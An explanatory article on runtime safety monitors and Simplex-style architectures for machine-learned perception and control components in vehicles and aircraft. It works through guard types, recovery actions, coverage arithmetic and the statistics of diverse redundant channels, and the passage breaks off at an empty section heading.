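# Safety Monitors for Machine-Learned Components in Safety-Critical Systems

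## How a safety monitor bounds trust in a learned component

A safety monitor is a separate part of a machine that checks, during operation, whether another part is about to cause harm, and intervenes if it is. It consists of a guard, which does the checking, and a recovery action, which the machine takes when the guard trips, such as braking, slowing down or switching to a simpler controller. The idea came from outside machine learning. Aircraft, railways and nuclear power plants all have protection systems like this. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) point out that most trading venues have something similar to stop extreme price movements, in a set of model safety arguments that the consultancy Adelard wrote for the British defence laboratory Dstl.

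Engineers now want to put learned components (parts whose behaviour comes from machine learning, such as a neural network that detects pedestrians or plans a path) into cars, aircraft and surgical robots, where a failure can kill someone. They cannot show that these components are safe in the way they would for ordinary software. They can instead leave the component unproven and try to prove that a much simpler monitor will catch its dangerous mistakes.

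### Why the usual checks fail on a neural network

Conventional safety engineering starts from a written specification of what each component must do. Engineers build the component, then check its code against the specification by testing, code analysis, and sometimes mathematical proof. A neural network has no such written specification. Its developers supply labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs fit them. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) states that the data are therefore the specification. Nobody can collect every combination of camera image and lidar scan (lidar measures distance with laser light), so this specification is always incomplete. Safety then depends on the network behaving sensibly on inputs between the examples, which some learning algorithms do not reliably ensure.

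Proving that a detector finds every car would require a formal definition of what it means for an image to contain a car, and no one knows how to write one. Researchers can prove narrower properties, such as that small changes to the pixels will not change the output, but according to the National Academies these methods do not scale to large, deep networks. The remaining option is testing, which can mislead. One network that seemed able to tell bears from dogs turned out to rely on snow in the background. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes two further difficulties: engineers struggle to trace why a network gave a particular answer, and networks often assign high confidence to wrong answers, so a raw confidence score does not reliably warn of errors.

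Simple road testing cannot feasibly demonstrate that accidents are as rare as they are with human drivers, or much rarer, as Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) note in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. Among the claims that seemed plausible for learned sensors in 2021, Bloomfield and colleagues list a tracker that identifies 80% of pedestrians visible for at least one second. Even with a far better tracker, developers would still have the hard task of showing that accidents are rare enough. Developers also retrain their networks often, and the changes from each round of training are not documented in a form that would help a verifier.

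### Moving the burden of proof

The case for a monitor is partly arithmetic. Call the share of accidents that the component would otherwise cause, and that the monitor prevents, the monitor's coverage. Then

accident rate = rate of dangerous situations the component creates × (1 − coverage).

Suppose the component creates a dangerous situation once in 100,000 km and the monitor's coverage is 99%. The vehicle then crashes once in 10 million km. To show that directly, with 95% confidence, a developer would have to drive about 30 million km without an accident. Supporting the two factors separately would take about 300,000 km without a dangerous situation and about 300 staged emergencies without a miss. The numbers are illustrative, but the hundredfold reduction in driving explains much of this approach's appeal. Terrosi and colleagues describe this reasoning in order to criticize it, and their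 objection comes up again below.

A monitor saves effort only if it is much easier to verify than the component. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore keep machine learning out of the guard in their template, because a learned guard might be as hard to verify as the sensor it checks, and the guard needs more assurance than the sensor. They build the recovery action from conventional software for the same reason. In *ASTM F3269*, an account of an industry standard for unmanned aircraft, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain that the monitoring parts must reach the assurance level that the component's own function would have required. If a wrong output could bring the aircraft down, the guard, the switch and the recovery action must all meet the highest level. Engineers still need the same amount of proof, but for parts they can verify.

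### The architecture, step by step

The learned component turns sensor data into an output, such as a list of objects or a steering command. In parallel, the guard receives its own measurements, ideally from different sensors, and checks them against the operational envelope, the set of states in which the learned component may stay in command. While the state is inside the envelope, a switch passes the component's output to the rest of the machine. When the guard trips, the switch disconnects the component and connects the recovery action.

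The guard has to trip some way before the true limit of safety, because detection, switching and recovery all take time. A weaker recovery action requires an earlier trip and therefore a smaller envelope. Designers also need a rule for giving control back. If the component regains command the moment the state re-enters the envelope, the system may switch rapidly between the component and the recovery action, a fault called chattering. Some of the guard's data may also come from unassured sources. The architecture that Nagarajan and colleagues describe adds an input manager, which checks such data for consistency before the guard relies on them.

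The monitor can check the component's output directly, or it can check only the behavior of the whole vehicle. The second arrangement doesn't depend on the component's internals, so a developer can in principle replace the network without changing the monitor. In the Simplex architecture, the best-known version of the switching design, the switch hands control to a verified backup controller before the system leaves the states from which that backup can keep it safe.

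All of this assumes that the guard and the component do not fail together. If both read the same data stream, a single fault in it can make both fail, which is known as a common-cause failure. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore ask for a specific analysis of how separate the sensor and the guard are.

### Three kinds of monitor

Guards vary widely in how much they compute. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (TIGARS), describe both ends of the range, in a passage repeated in the 2021 templates. At the simple end, a guard compares readings from two different sensors, such as the distances measured by a lidar and a stereo camera. At the complex end, it evaluates a complicated set of equations and constraints. Their example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a formal model of careful driving from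 2017.

A comparison-based monitor trips when two measurements of the same quantity differ by more than a set tolerance. A complex-function monitor evaluates many equations about the vehicle and its surroundings. Rule-based monitors fall between these two and check one simple condition that must always hold. In an example from industrial robotics, Ferreira and colleagues describe a monitor meant to keep a mobile platform from hitting people. It compares the platform's braking distance with the distance to any obstacle that a laser senses.

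For example, a car travels at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) towards a stopped lorry. It can brake at 6 metres per second squared, and the guard and brakes take half a second to respond. The car covers 12.5 metres during the delay and 52 metres while braking, so it needs about 65 metres to stop.

If the camera puts the lorry at 120 metres and the lidar puts it at 80, a comparison-based monitor with a tolerance of 5 metres trips. It trips early, but the disagreement alone does not establish which sensor is wrong or whether the car is in danger. A rule-based monitor trips when the lidar distance falls to 65 metres, regardless of why the car has not slowed down. An RSS monitor uses both vehicles' speeds and allows for the car speeding up during the response time. If the car could accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared in that time, RSS requires about 69 metres behind a stopped lorry.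 If the lorry is doing 90 km/h and can brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared, RSS requires only about 30 metres, because the lorry would also need some distance to stop.

| Situation | Comparison of lidar and camera | Stopping-distance rule | RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera measures 120 m, lidar 80 m (correct) | Trips at once | Trips at 65 m | Trips at 69 m |
| Both sensors correct, but the planner does not brake | Never trips | Trips at 65 m | Trips at 69 m |
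| Heavy spray hides the lorry from both sensors | Never trips | Never trips | Never trips |
| Lorry moving at 90 km/h, 40 m ahead | Does not trip | Trips needlessly | Does not trip |

The second row shows the main weakness of comparison, which detects measurement errors but not bad decisions. The last row shows the main weakness of the simple rule, which would make ordinary motorway driving impossible unless drivers left larger gaps than they do. RSS handles both cases correctly, but it needs the lorry's speed and position in the lane, and an assumption about how hard the lorry can brake. If a learned perception system supplies the speed and position, using the monitor still requires some of the trust it was meant to remove. None of the three works in the spray, because each depends on at least one sensor registering the lorry.

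In aviation, the "complex function" is the function that needs monitoring. Nagarajan and colleagues define it as a function performed by an untrusted, less trusted or unassured system, and Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) equates it with the learned component. The current edition of the standard (ASTM, 2021) describes a monitor that disengages the complex function and starts a recovery function, an approach known in aviation as run-time assurance. The TIGARS notes adapt their architecture diagram from the standard's first edition and show a "complex function monitor" beside the safety monitor. That phrase could mean a monitor of the complex function or a monitor that is itself complex. Here it always means a monitor that itself evaluates many equations, as RSS does. Aviation writers also tend to use "safety monitor" for the guard alone,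 whereas here it covers both the guard and the recovery action.

### What the guard measures

Bloomfield and colleagues also sort guards by what they check: the surroundings, the inner state of the learned component, or its behaviour.

An environment guard looks for conditions in which the component is known to perform badly. Their simplest example is a photocell that detects when the light is too poor to fly a drone. Such a guard doesn't have to interpret the scene. In the lorry example, it would trip on the heavy spray before any lorry came into view, so it is the only guard so far that helps with the third row of the table. Subtler conditions are harder to detect, and the National Academies warn that a detector for "outside the design conditions" will make errors of its own if it relies on a learned component.

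A health guard checks for signs that the component is having difficulty. One method, attribution-based confidence, first scores how much each feature of the input contributed to the network's answer. It makes many altered copies of the input, changing the high-scoring features most often, and runs the network on each copy. The confidence is the share of copies that produce the original answer. If the network still labels only 55 of 100 altered pictures of the lorry as "lorry", the guard trips. The method works on any network because it doesn't examine the network's internals. But it can miss an error when a strange object produces the same wrong answer in all 100 copies, so Bloomfield and colleagues would use it only alongside other guards.

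A behaviour guard checks inputs and outputs against fixed bounds, such as a maximum speed that drops in bad weather. The stopping-distance rule and RSS are both of this type. The lidar and camera comparison fits better under health, which in this classification includes independent measurement of simple quantities. Behaviour guards work best on the vehicle as a whole. A network's raw output can swing widely after a tiny change in the input, so it is hard to set a sensible range for it, and the guard does not trip if every swing stays inside that range.

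### Recovery actions

When a guard trips, something has to happen, and Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish four possibilities:

- course correction, which overrides the controller for a moment;
- degraded operation, such as driving more slowly or with fewer functions;
- halting, which puts the system temporarily into a safe state from which it can resume;
- aborting, which returns it to its starting point or shuts it down for good.

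For example, Nagarajan and colleagues report that the monitor on an experimental cargo aircraft of the German Aerospace Center ends the flight if the aircraft crosses a virtual fence, so that it never flies over a populated area.

The right response depends on what the guard has detected. When the stopping-distance rule trips at 65 metres, full braking is the only adequate response. When two sensors disagree at 80 metres, full braking on a motorway could cause a crash, so it is better to ease off while taking more measurements. If every sensor fails, the fallback, called "eyes closed", is to slow down and stop.

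Researchers have studied recovery much less than detection, which Ferreira and colleagues find worrying. They usually recommend switching to a simpler controller that does not need the faulty perception. For a car or drone that steers by vision, such a controller often does not exist, because without the network the vehicle has no usable picture of its surroundings. Designers then fall back on a human driver or emergency braking. The driver may not react in time, and an emergency stop on a motorway is itself dangerous, so even perfect detection would leave a good deal of risk.

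### Two questions of feasibility

Before building anything, a designer has to answer two questions that Bloomfield and colleagues posed in 2020 and kept in the later templates. Is there a safe and useful envelope that engineers can describe in terms that are easier to assure than the learned component itself? And can the system detect that it is leaving the envelope and act in response? The detection must come early enough for the response to prevent harm.

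For the lorry, the envelope requires the gap ahead to exceed the stopping distance. The system's ability to detect a departure from the envelope depends on the lidar's range. If rain cuts that range to 50 metres, a guard that needs 65 metres at 90 km/h cannot work at that speed. The same stopping equation gives a top speed of about 78 km/h for 50 metres, so in such rain the envelope must include a speed cap, and the car needs a way to determine how far its lidar can reach.

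A safety monitor does less to limit the trust placed in a learned component when it needs information that only such a component can supply. Ferreira and colleagues consider an emergency braking system that should stop for pedestrians but only slow slightly for a moving vehicle. A laser sensor cannot tell the two apart, and a rule written over raw camera pixels would be meaningless. A monitor that stopped the car for every object would be safe but nearly useless. To distinguish pedestrians from vehicles, the monitor would need the same kind of network it is meant to check. Monitors therefore reduce the need to trust a learned component more when danger depends on distance and speed than when it depends on what an object is.

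A safety monitor may bound trust in a learned component for some parts of its function but not others. Nagarajan and colleagues describe checking, at every operating point of the monitored function, whether a guard can detect misbehaviour and a recovery action can keep the system safe. If either is missing, the designer must build it or forbid operation at that point.

### Counting interventions

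Terrosi and colleagues sort what a monitor does into four outcomes. For example, in a hypothetical set of 10,000 approaches to slow or stopped vehicles, the learned component alone would crash in 20. The monitor prevents 18 of those crashes and fails to prevent 2. In the other 9,980 approaches no intervention is necessary, but the monitor intervenes in 200 and leaves 9,780 alone.

Coverage is 18 out of 20, or 90%. An unnecessary intervention is a false alarm, and the false alarm rate is 200 out of 9,980, or about 2%. Even at these rates, 200 of the 218 interventions that passengers experience, or 92%, are unnecessary. This happens with any monitor whose component is usually right, because real emergencies are so rare that false alarms outnumber them even when the false alarm rate is low.

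Permissiveness is how much useful behaviour the monitor allows the component. LAAS-CNRS, a French laboratory that builds tools for writing safety rules, defines it as the ability to ensure safety without reducing what the system can do. In the count above, the 98% of harmless approaches that proceed without intervention are a rough measure of permissiveness, but this measure leaves out restrictions that never appear as interventions. For example, a car permanently limited to 30 km/h might produce no false alarms and still be of little use.

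False alarms can also do harm. Suppose that 2 of the 200 needless brakings cause rear-end crashes. Coverage is still 90%, because it counts only the crashes that the component would have caused. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures that avoid this problem. Safety Gain is the net hazard that the monitor removes, Residual Hazard is the hazard that remains compared with a perfect component, and Availability Cost is the useful work lost. If every crash counts equally, the Safety Gain here is 16 crashes per 10,000 approaches and the Residual Hazard is 4. The two add up to the 20 that the unmonitored component would have caused. The measures can also account for crashes of different severity, but someone must then decide how bad each outcome is.

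Terrosi and colleagues call the multiplication at the start an illusory shortcut, because coverage depends on the component as well as on the monitor. Suppose that more training removes 11 of the component's 20 crashes, all of which the monitor would have prevented, but introduces one new crash that the monitor misses. Without the monitor, the component would now crash 10 times, and the monitor prevents 7 of those crashes. Coverage has fallen from 90% to 70%, and the vehicle now crashes 3 times instead of 2, although the component alone crashes half as often and the monitor is unchanged. In their simulations, Terrosi and colleagues saw coverage fall as a component improved. A developer who retrains the network every few weeks therefore has to measure coverage again each time, on the emergencies that the new version produces, and loses much of the saving in testing that made the monitor attractive.

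## Probability models: what a second, different sensor adds

A comparison-based monitor has the simplest guard of the three kinds, because the guard does little more than subtract one number from another. The monitor reduces reliance on a learned component only to the extent that the second measurement is right when the first is wrong. The main difficulty is estimating how often that happens.

### The tolerance test

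The tolerance has to allow for noise in both measurements. Suppose that at 80 metres a stereo camera's distance readings have a standard deviation of 2 metres around the true distance, and that the lidar's noise is negligible. With a tolerance of 5 metres, noise alone triggers the guard in about 1.2% of comparisons. At ten comparisons a second, this causes a false alarm about every eight seconds on average.

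Designers can widen the tolerance, but then larger errors pass unnoticed. They can also require the disagreement to last. If the guard acts only after three disagreements in a row, and the noise in each reading is independent of the last, false alarms fall to about one in 15 hours. This adds a fifth of a second, during which a car at 90 km/h travels 5 metres. The slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 airliner use both a tolerance and a delay, according to Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Two programs run on separate microprocessors, and the system disconnects after a preset delay if their outputs differ by more than a threshold.

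One fixed tolerance does not suit every distance. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, the Mobileye paper that introduced RSS, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue that reasonably priced sensors cannot locate a vehicle 150 metres away to within 10 centimetres, but that an error of 10%, or 15 metres, is feasible. That suggests setting the tolerance as a percentage. However, they also show that a 5-metre error at that range, which is under 3.5%, can make a vehicle stopped at the roadside appear to be in the car's own lane. A guard therefore needs a separate, much tighter tolerance for position across the road.

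The two measurements must also refer to the same moment. If a car closes on a stopped lorry at 25 metres per second and the camera image is a tenth of a second older than the lidar scan, two perfect sensors will differ by 2.5 metres, which is half the tolerance. The guard needs time stamps from a common clock and must use the closing speed to project the older reading forward. An error of 2 metres per second in that speed then leaves a discrepancy of only 20 centimetres. The guard must also match objects between the two sensors, because a camera reading for the lorry and a lidar reading for another car beside it can differ without a fault in either sensor.

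Bloomfield and colleagues tried this kind of comparison on a modified golf cart. The data the stereo camera system used to calculate distance scattered widely, especially for close objects, and the scatter depended on how many objects the software had detected. Because the noise changed with the scene, a good tolerance was hard to choose.

### Which channel to believe

When the camera measures the lorry's distance as 120 metres and the lidar measures 80, the guard can detect a fault but cannot determine which sensor is wrong. This matters little if the whole system has a safe state. Knight and Leveson describe railway signalling around Gothenburg in which two programs computed the signals, and the lights turned red if the results differed. The A310 could disconnect its flap controls because backup procedures allowed the aircraft to keep flying and land, but a car on a motorway has no equally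 safe state.

Designers can decide in advance which channel to trust. On the golf cart, Bloomfield and colleagues used the lidar distance as long as the object detector had found a vehicle, and kept the stereo camera as a check. They acknowledge that ranking the channels loses some of the benefit of having two. This approach performs worst when the lidar is wrong and the camera is right.

With a third channel, the system can vote. If a radar puts the lorry at 82 metres, the median of the three readings is 82 and the camera is the outlier. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether an obstacle is ahead, the system can follow the majority. The voting rule affects missed obstacles and false alarms differently. The table assumes that each detector misses 15% of obstacles, raises a false alarm on 2% of clear stretches of road, and fails independently of the others.

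| Rule for reporting an obstacle | Obstacles missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 15% | 2% |
| Either of two | 2.25% | 3.96% |
| Both of two | 27.75% | 0.04% |
| At least two of three | 6.1% | 0.12% |

A majority vote of three detectors improves on a single detector in both columns, which explains its popularity. Raising an alarm when either of two detectors fires misses fewer obstacles but nearly doubles the false alarms. All the multi-detector figures depend on the detectors' errors being independent.

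### When both sensors miss

If neither sensor registers the lorry, the two outputs agree and a comparison-based monitor does not trip. The chance of this is

P(both miss) = p₁ × p₂ + covariance,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. The covariance measures how far the misses tend to coincide. It is zero if a miss by one sensor makes a miss by the other neither more nor less likely. It can also be calculated from the correlation, which runs from 0 for unrelated misses to 1 for identical ones when the miss rates are equal:

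covariance = correlation × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

In their 2021 templates, Bloomfield and colleagues describe two object detectors that use different cameras and each find 85% of objects. They suggest that a developer who has shown the failures to be independent might claim that both miss a vehicle 2% of the time (0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%). If the failures instead have a correlation of 0.3, the covariance adds about 3.8 percentage points (0.3 × 0.15 × 0.85), and both miss about 6.1% of the time. If the second detector serves as a monitor for the first, it then catches only 60% of the first one's misses instead of 85%.

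When errors are this frequent, a modest set of recordings can show whether the misses are independent. Among 10,000 labelled vehicles, we would expect 225 shared misses if they were independent and about 608 if their correlation were 0.3. Bloomfield and colleagues add that the figure will vary with weather, time of day and speed, and recommend using the worst case where possible.

They also calculate that if five independent sensors each find 90% of the objects present (a recall of 0.9), a majority vote finds 99.1%. This is correct, since the chances that exactly three, four or five sensors find an object are 7.3%, 32.8% and 59.0%, which add up to 99.1%. They give the same figure for precision, the share of reported objects that really exist, but that holds only when half the cases contain an object. If one case in ten does, the majority vote's precision would be about 99.99%.

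Even a small shared weakness can nearly triple the majority's misses. Suppose that 2% of objects are of a kind absent from all five sensors' training data, that every sensor misses these, and that the sensors fail independently on the rest. Each sensor still detects 90% of objects overall, but the majority now misses 2.5% instead of 0.9%. Adding more sensors with the same gap in their training data could not bring the figure below 2%. Bloomfield and colleagues say unfamiliar objects are a likely source of such consistent errors. They expect errors in rain to be less consistent, and so easier to notice.

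### From a billion hours to a hundred thousand

Much larger reductions in test data appear possible when failures are rare. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a target of no more than one safety-critical sensing mistake per 10⁹ hours of driving. Checking one sensing system against that target would take about 10⁹ hours of data, which they compare to recording 3.3 million cars for a year. They instead propose building three separately engineered subsystems, each using a different technology. The car treats a situation as safe if at least two of them classify it as safe.

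Suppose each subsystem has at most a probability p per hour of missing a danger, and at most the same probability of reporting a "ghost", a danger that does not exist. The majority misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. If each of the three possible pairs fails together with probability at most cp², the majority's miss rate is at most 3cp². Ghosts add at most the same amount, for a total of at most 6cp². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the limit on joint failures c-approximate independence, and c equals 1 if the failures are fully independent. In that case, a p of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ meets the target, and about 10⁵ hours of data are enough to test each subsystem. Engineers can also replay the same recordings whenever they update the software.

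The derivation is sound, but its result depends on c, which the paper supports with physical reasoning and no measurements. Radar works well in bad weather but can be confused by irrelevant metal objects, while a camera has the opposite strengths. Fog, heavy rain and snow impair both camera and lidar, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to produce ghosts from particles in the air. Because they count misses and ghosts separately, these errors would not count as a joint failure. The argument is reasonable for light fog but weaker for spray thick enough to hide a lorry from both sensors.

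Even a small share of common-cause failures removes most of the benefit of a second channel. If two channels each fail at about 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour and are independent, they fail together at about 10⁻⁹ per hour. If instead 1% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, they fail together at about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is 300 times the target, and c is about 330 instead of 1.

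A test of 10⁵ hours would probably not reveal the problem. On average, it would produce about three failures of each channel but only 0.03 shared failures, so there would be a 97% chance of seeing no shared failures. To meet the target with a 1% common-cause share, each channel would have to fail no more than once in 10⁷ hours. Redundancy would still reduce the test data needed by a factor of 100, but not by the factor of 10,000 claimed in the original argument.

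Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, had reached a similar conclusion about ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at extremely low failure rates, and that subjective arguments are too weak to justify adopting it as an axiom. Engineers can measure correlation between common errors, as in the example of the 10,000 vehicles, but they then have to assume that rare errors behave the same way.

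### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The best-known test of independence concerns programs written by people. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a vote among the outputs is supposed to mask each team's mistakes. The idea comes from hardware, where parts wear out at different times. NASA's *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that redundancy does not automatically give the same benefit against design faults.

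Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, write 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar echoes, checked 15 geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared 241 results per input with those of a trusted reference program.

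Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at the observed rates, there would have been about 126 shared failures on average. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

Having the programmers work in different places did little to prevent shared failures. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. Some of the shared mistakes involved geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Four programmers compared the cosines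 of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds numbers.

The result started a long dispute with Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students. They argued that the experiment used a small problem and a casual development process, and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study of six programs in six languages, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

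Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because different faults in unrelated parts of two programs can make both fail on the same input. Only a statistical test of the failures can establish independence, and they found no evidence that the Los Angeles group had done one. The NASA experiment, in which one of the critics took part, did include such a test. It used 20 programs from four universities, developed by a method close to the critics' own, and the test also rejected independence.

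Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument, but their results still show a benefit from redundancy. Their programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, while groups of three using a majority vote failed on 0.004%, an improvement of about 18 times. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on roughly one input in a million, an improvement of several hundred times. In the NASA experiment the rate fell from 0.6% to 0.02%. Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed Knight and Leveson's data and data from a later programming competition with thousands of entrants, and estimated the average benefit of a second program at one or two orders of magnitude.

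The critics objected that a voting system gives a wrong answer only when the programs make similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed, which is true of an aircraft's flight controls. The objection matters more for a monitor that can stop the machine safely, because it can do so when two programs give different wrong answers, and only matching errors are dangerous. This helps with measured distances, which can be wrong in many ways, but not with a yes-or-no question such as whether a pedestrian is present, because two detectors that are both wrong must agree.

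### Why difficulty produces shared failures

In 1985 Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a model that explains how programs can be developed independently and still fail together. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the difficulty of an input, defined as the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Two programs chosen independently both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs,

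P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance cannot be negative, so on average two programs do worse than independence predicts unless every input is equally hard.

The same reasoning applies to sensors if weather is part of the input. Suppose heavy rain falls during 10% of driving, and each of two similar cameras misses 60% of obstacles in rain and 10% in dry weather, or 15% overall. Even if the cameras fail independently within each kind of weather, both miss the same obstacle 36% of the time in rain and 1% of the time in dry weather, or 4.5% overall. That is twice the 2.25% from multiplying their overall rates. An engineer who looked only at the average would also overlook the 36% joint miss rate in rain.

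Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to channels developed by different methods, for which different inputs may be difficult. Their version replaces the variance with the covariance between the two channels' difficulties, which can be negative. If one camera is replaced with a sensor that misses 6% of obstacles in rain and 16% in dry weather, that sensor still misses 15% overall, but the pair misses only 1.8%, compared with 2.25% if their failures were independent. This is the strongest theoretical reason to pair a camera with a radar instead of a second camera. The benefit depends on different conditions being difficult for each sensor, and engineers have to establish this for the conditions in which they intend the vehicle to drive.

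Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure*, observe that it is easy to claim that a diverse pair is more reliable than either channel, but it can be hard to assess the pair's actual reliability. The models show how that reliability depends on the difficulty of the inputs, but nobody knows those difficulties for rare failures.

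### Shared errors in learned components

Neural networks can fail together for some of the same reasons as people, and for a few others. Two networks may learn from the same images, with the same labelling mistakes and gaps. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend different training data, network designs and software tools for each channel, and sensors from different manufacturers. They also say developers should not assume independence and should measure correlation where they can.

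A single network's errors on successive images are often far from independent. The 2021 templates report results for a pedestrian-tracking system on a standard set of videos. The system missed about 24% of pedestrian appearances in individual frames and lost about 22% of the pedestrians almost completely, tracking them for less than a fifth of the time they were in view. If errors were independent between frames, hardly any pedestrian would be missed so persistently. Certain people were apparently hard for the network to detect in every frame. A monitor that relies on the next image to correct the last one would gain little for those people.

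Retraining can create shared failures where none existed. Bloomfield and colleagues trained a network to separate normal computer traffic from attacks, then retrained it with twice as much data. Its accuracy on 170,603 test sessions rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it misclassified 784 sessions that it had previously got right. These "regression faults" were under 0.5% of the sessions but nearly half of the remaining errors. If a camera network worked correctly in some cases where the lidar failed, retraining could make it fail in those cases too, even as its average score improved. Bloomfield and colleagues did not test this in a vehicle, but the possibility is consistent with the fall in coverage that Terrosi and colleagues saw in simulation.

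Developers can try to make different cases difficult for each network. In another experiment on the same traffic data, the researchers treated a case as difficult if the first network gave it a middling score. They trained a second network only on those cases and used it whenever the first was unsure. The combination did significantly better than a single network. However, the second network never receives the cases on which the first is confidently wrong, which are the errors a safety monitor most needs to catch.

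Language models have revived N-version programming by lowering the cost of writing extra programs, which was a major obstacle. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started generating many versions from one specification. Lower cost does not solve the problem that Knight and Leveson found, and programs written by one model might share even more misconceptions than programs written by 27 students.

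### Pairing a complex channel with a simple one

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how to avoid estimating the correlation. In the system it analyses, either of two channels can bring about a safe state. Channel A is complex and presumably contains faults, so engineers can claim only that it rarely fails. Channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may contain no faults, so engineers estimate the probability that it is perfect, meaning that it will never fail in use.

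The system fails only if A fails and B is imperfect. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Then

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ P(A fails on a demand) × P(B is imperfect).

The probability that A fails on a demand can be multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect. Multiplying two failure rates was not valid because a hard demand may cause both channels to fail. Whether B is perfect doesn't vary with the demand, so once the two probabilities are known, a failure of A on a particular demand does not change the chance that B is perfect. If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, uses the same product and extends the reasoning to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

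The engineers' uncertainty can still introduce dependence. Nobody knows either probability exactly, and a reason to doubt one, such as a mistake in the shared requirements, may be a reason to doubt the other. Littlewood and Rushby show that, under plausible assumptions, estimates of three quantities are enough for a cautious bound. A simple version adds C, the probability that some shared flaw defeats both channels, to the product of the two probabilities. If C is one in a million, the bound of one in 100,000 hardly changes. If C is one in 1,000, the bound rises to about one in 1,000. They also extend the analysis to channels that act when they should not, and apply it to monitored aircraft systems, where a needless intervention can be dangerous.

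This argument suits a learned component better than any argument that relies on independence. The network can be channel A, and a simple guard with its recovery action can be channel B. When developers retrain the network, they must measure its failure rate again, but not how its new errors overlap with the guard's. The bound still holds even if coverage falls.

A guard also depends on its sensors, which can fail even when its program is perfect. Heavy spray, for example, can hide a lorry from a lidar. Suppose the network misses a stopped vehicle once in 1,000 approaches, and there is a 1% chance that the guard's logic is imperfect. Multiplying the two gives one failure in 100,000 approaches. If the lidar is also blind in 5% of the cases that the network misses, this adds five failures in 100,000. The guard's simple logic removes the need to trust the network's program, but the designers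 still have to find out how often the same weather prevents both sensors from detecting a vehicle.

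## Proofs for simple rules with a backup controller

Littlewood and Rushby's bound helps only if engineers have good reason to believe the simple channel is perfect. A mathematical proof can supply that reason for a rule-based monitor, whose guard may be one line of arithmetic. The proof has to cover the recovery action as well as the guard.

### From factory upgrades to Simplex

The standard design for such proofs, the Simplex architecture, began as a way to upgrade industrial software. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory that refused an improvement to its process because the last change to the control code had stopped production. Running the software on several computers and taking a majority vote did not make upgrades safer. If engineers upgraded only a minority of the computers, the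 others outvoted them and the improvement had no effect, but if they upgraded the majority, a bug in the new version could make the whole system fail.

Simplex lets its controllers give quite different commands, provided that each keeps the machine within its safety limits. A trusted "safety unit" contains the simple controller and handles the new software's communication with the rest of the system, so it can cut the new software off. Sha and colleagues demonstrated this with a personal computer that balanced an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a controller keeps correcting it. They invited the audience to rewrite the control software while it ran and to insert any bugs they liked. Sha and colleagues report that these changes could improve the control but not degrade it.

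*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with a sorting problem. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list but prevent it from adding, deleting or altering items. They then check that the result is in order, which takes much less time than sorting. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct, even if a person sorting by hand replaces the fast program.

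A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether the command is the right one. Sha's solution is to check the state the command would lead to. A machine can safely execute a command of unknown quality as long as the simple controller could still recover afterwards. This differs from the N-version approach, which relies on differences between the channels. According to Foo's slides on Sha's 2001 paper, both titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, the paper's main conclusion is that reliability depends less on the degree of diversity than on having a simple, reliable core for the critical functions.

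### The inductive argument

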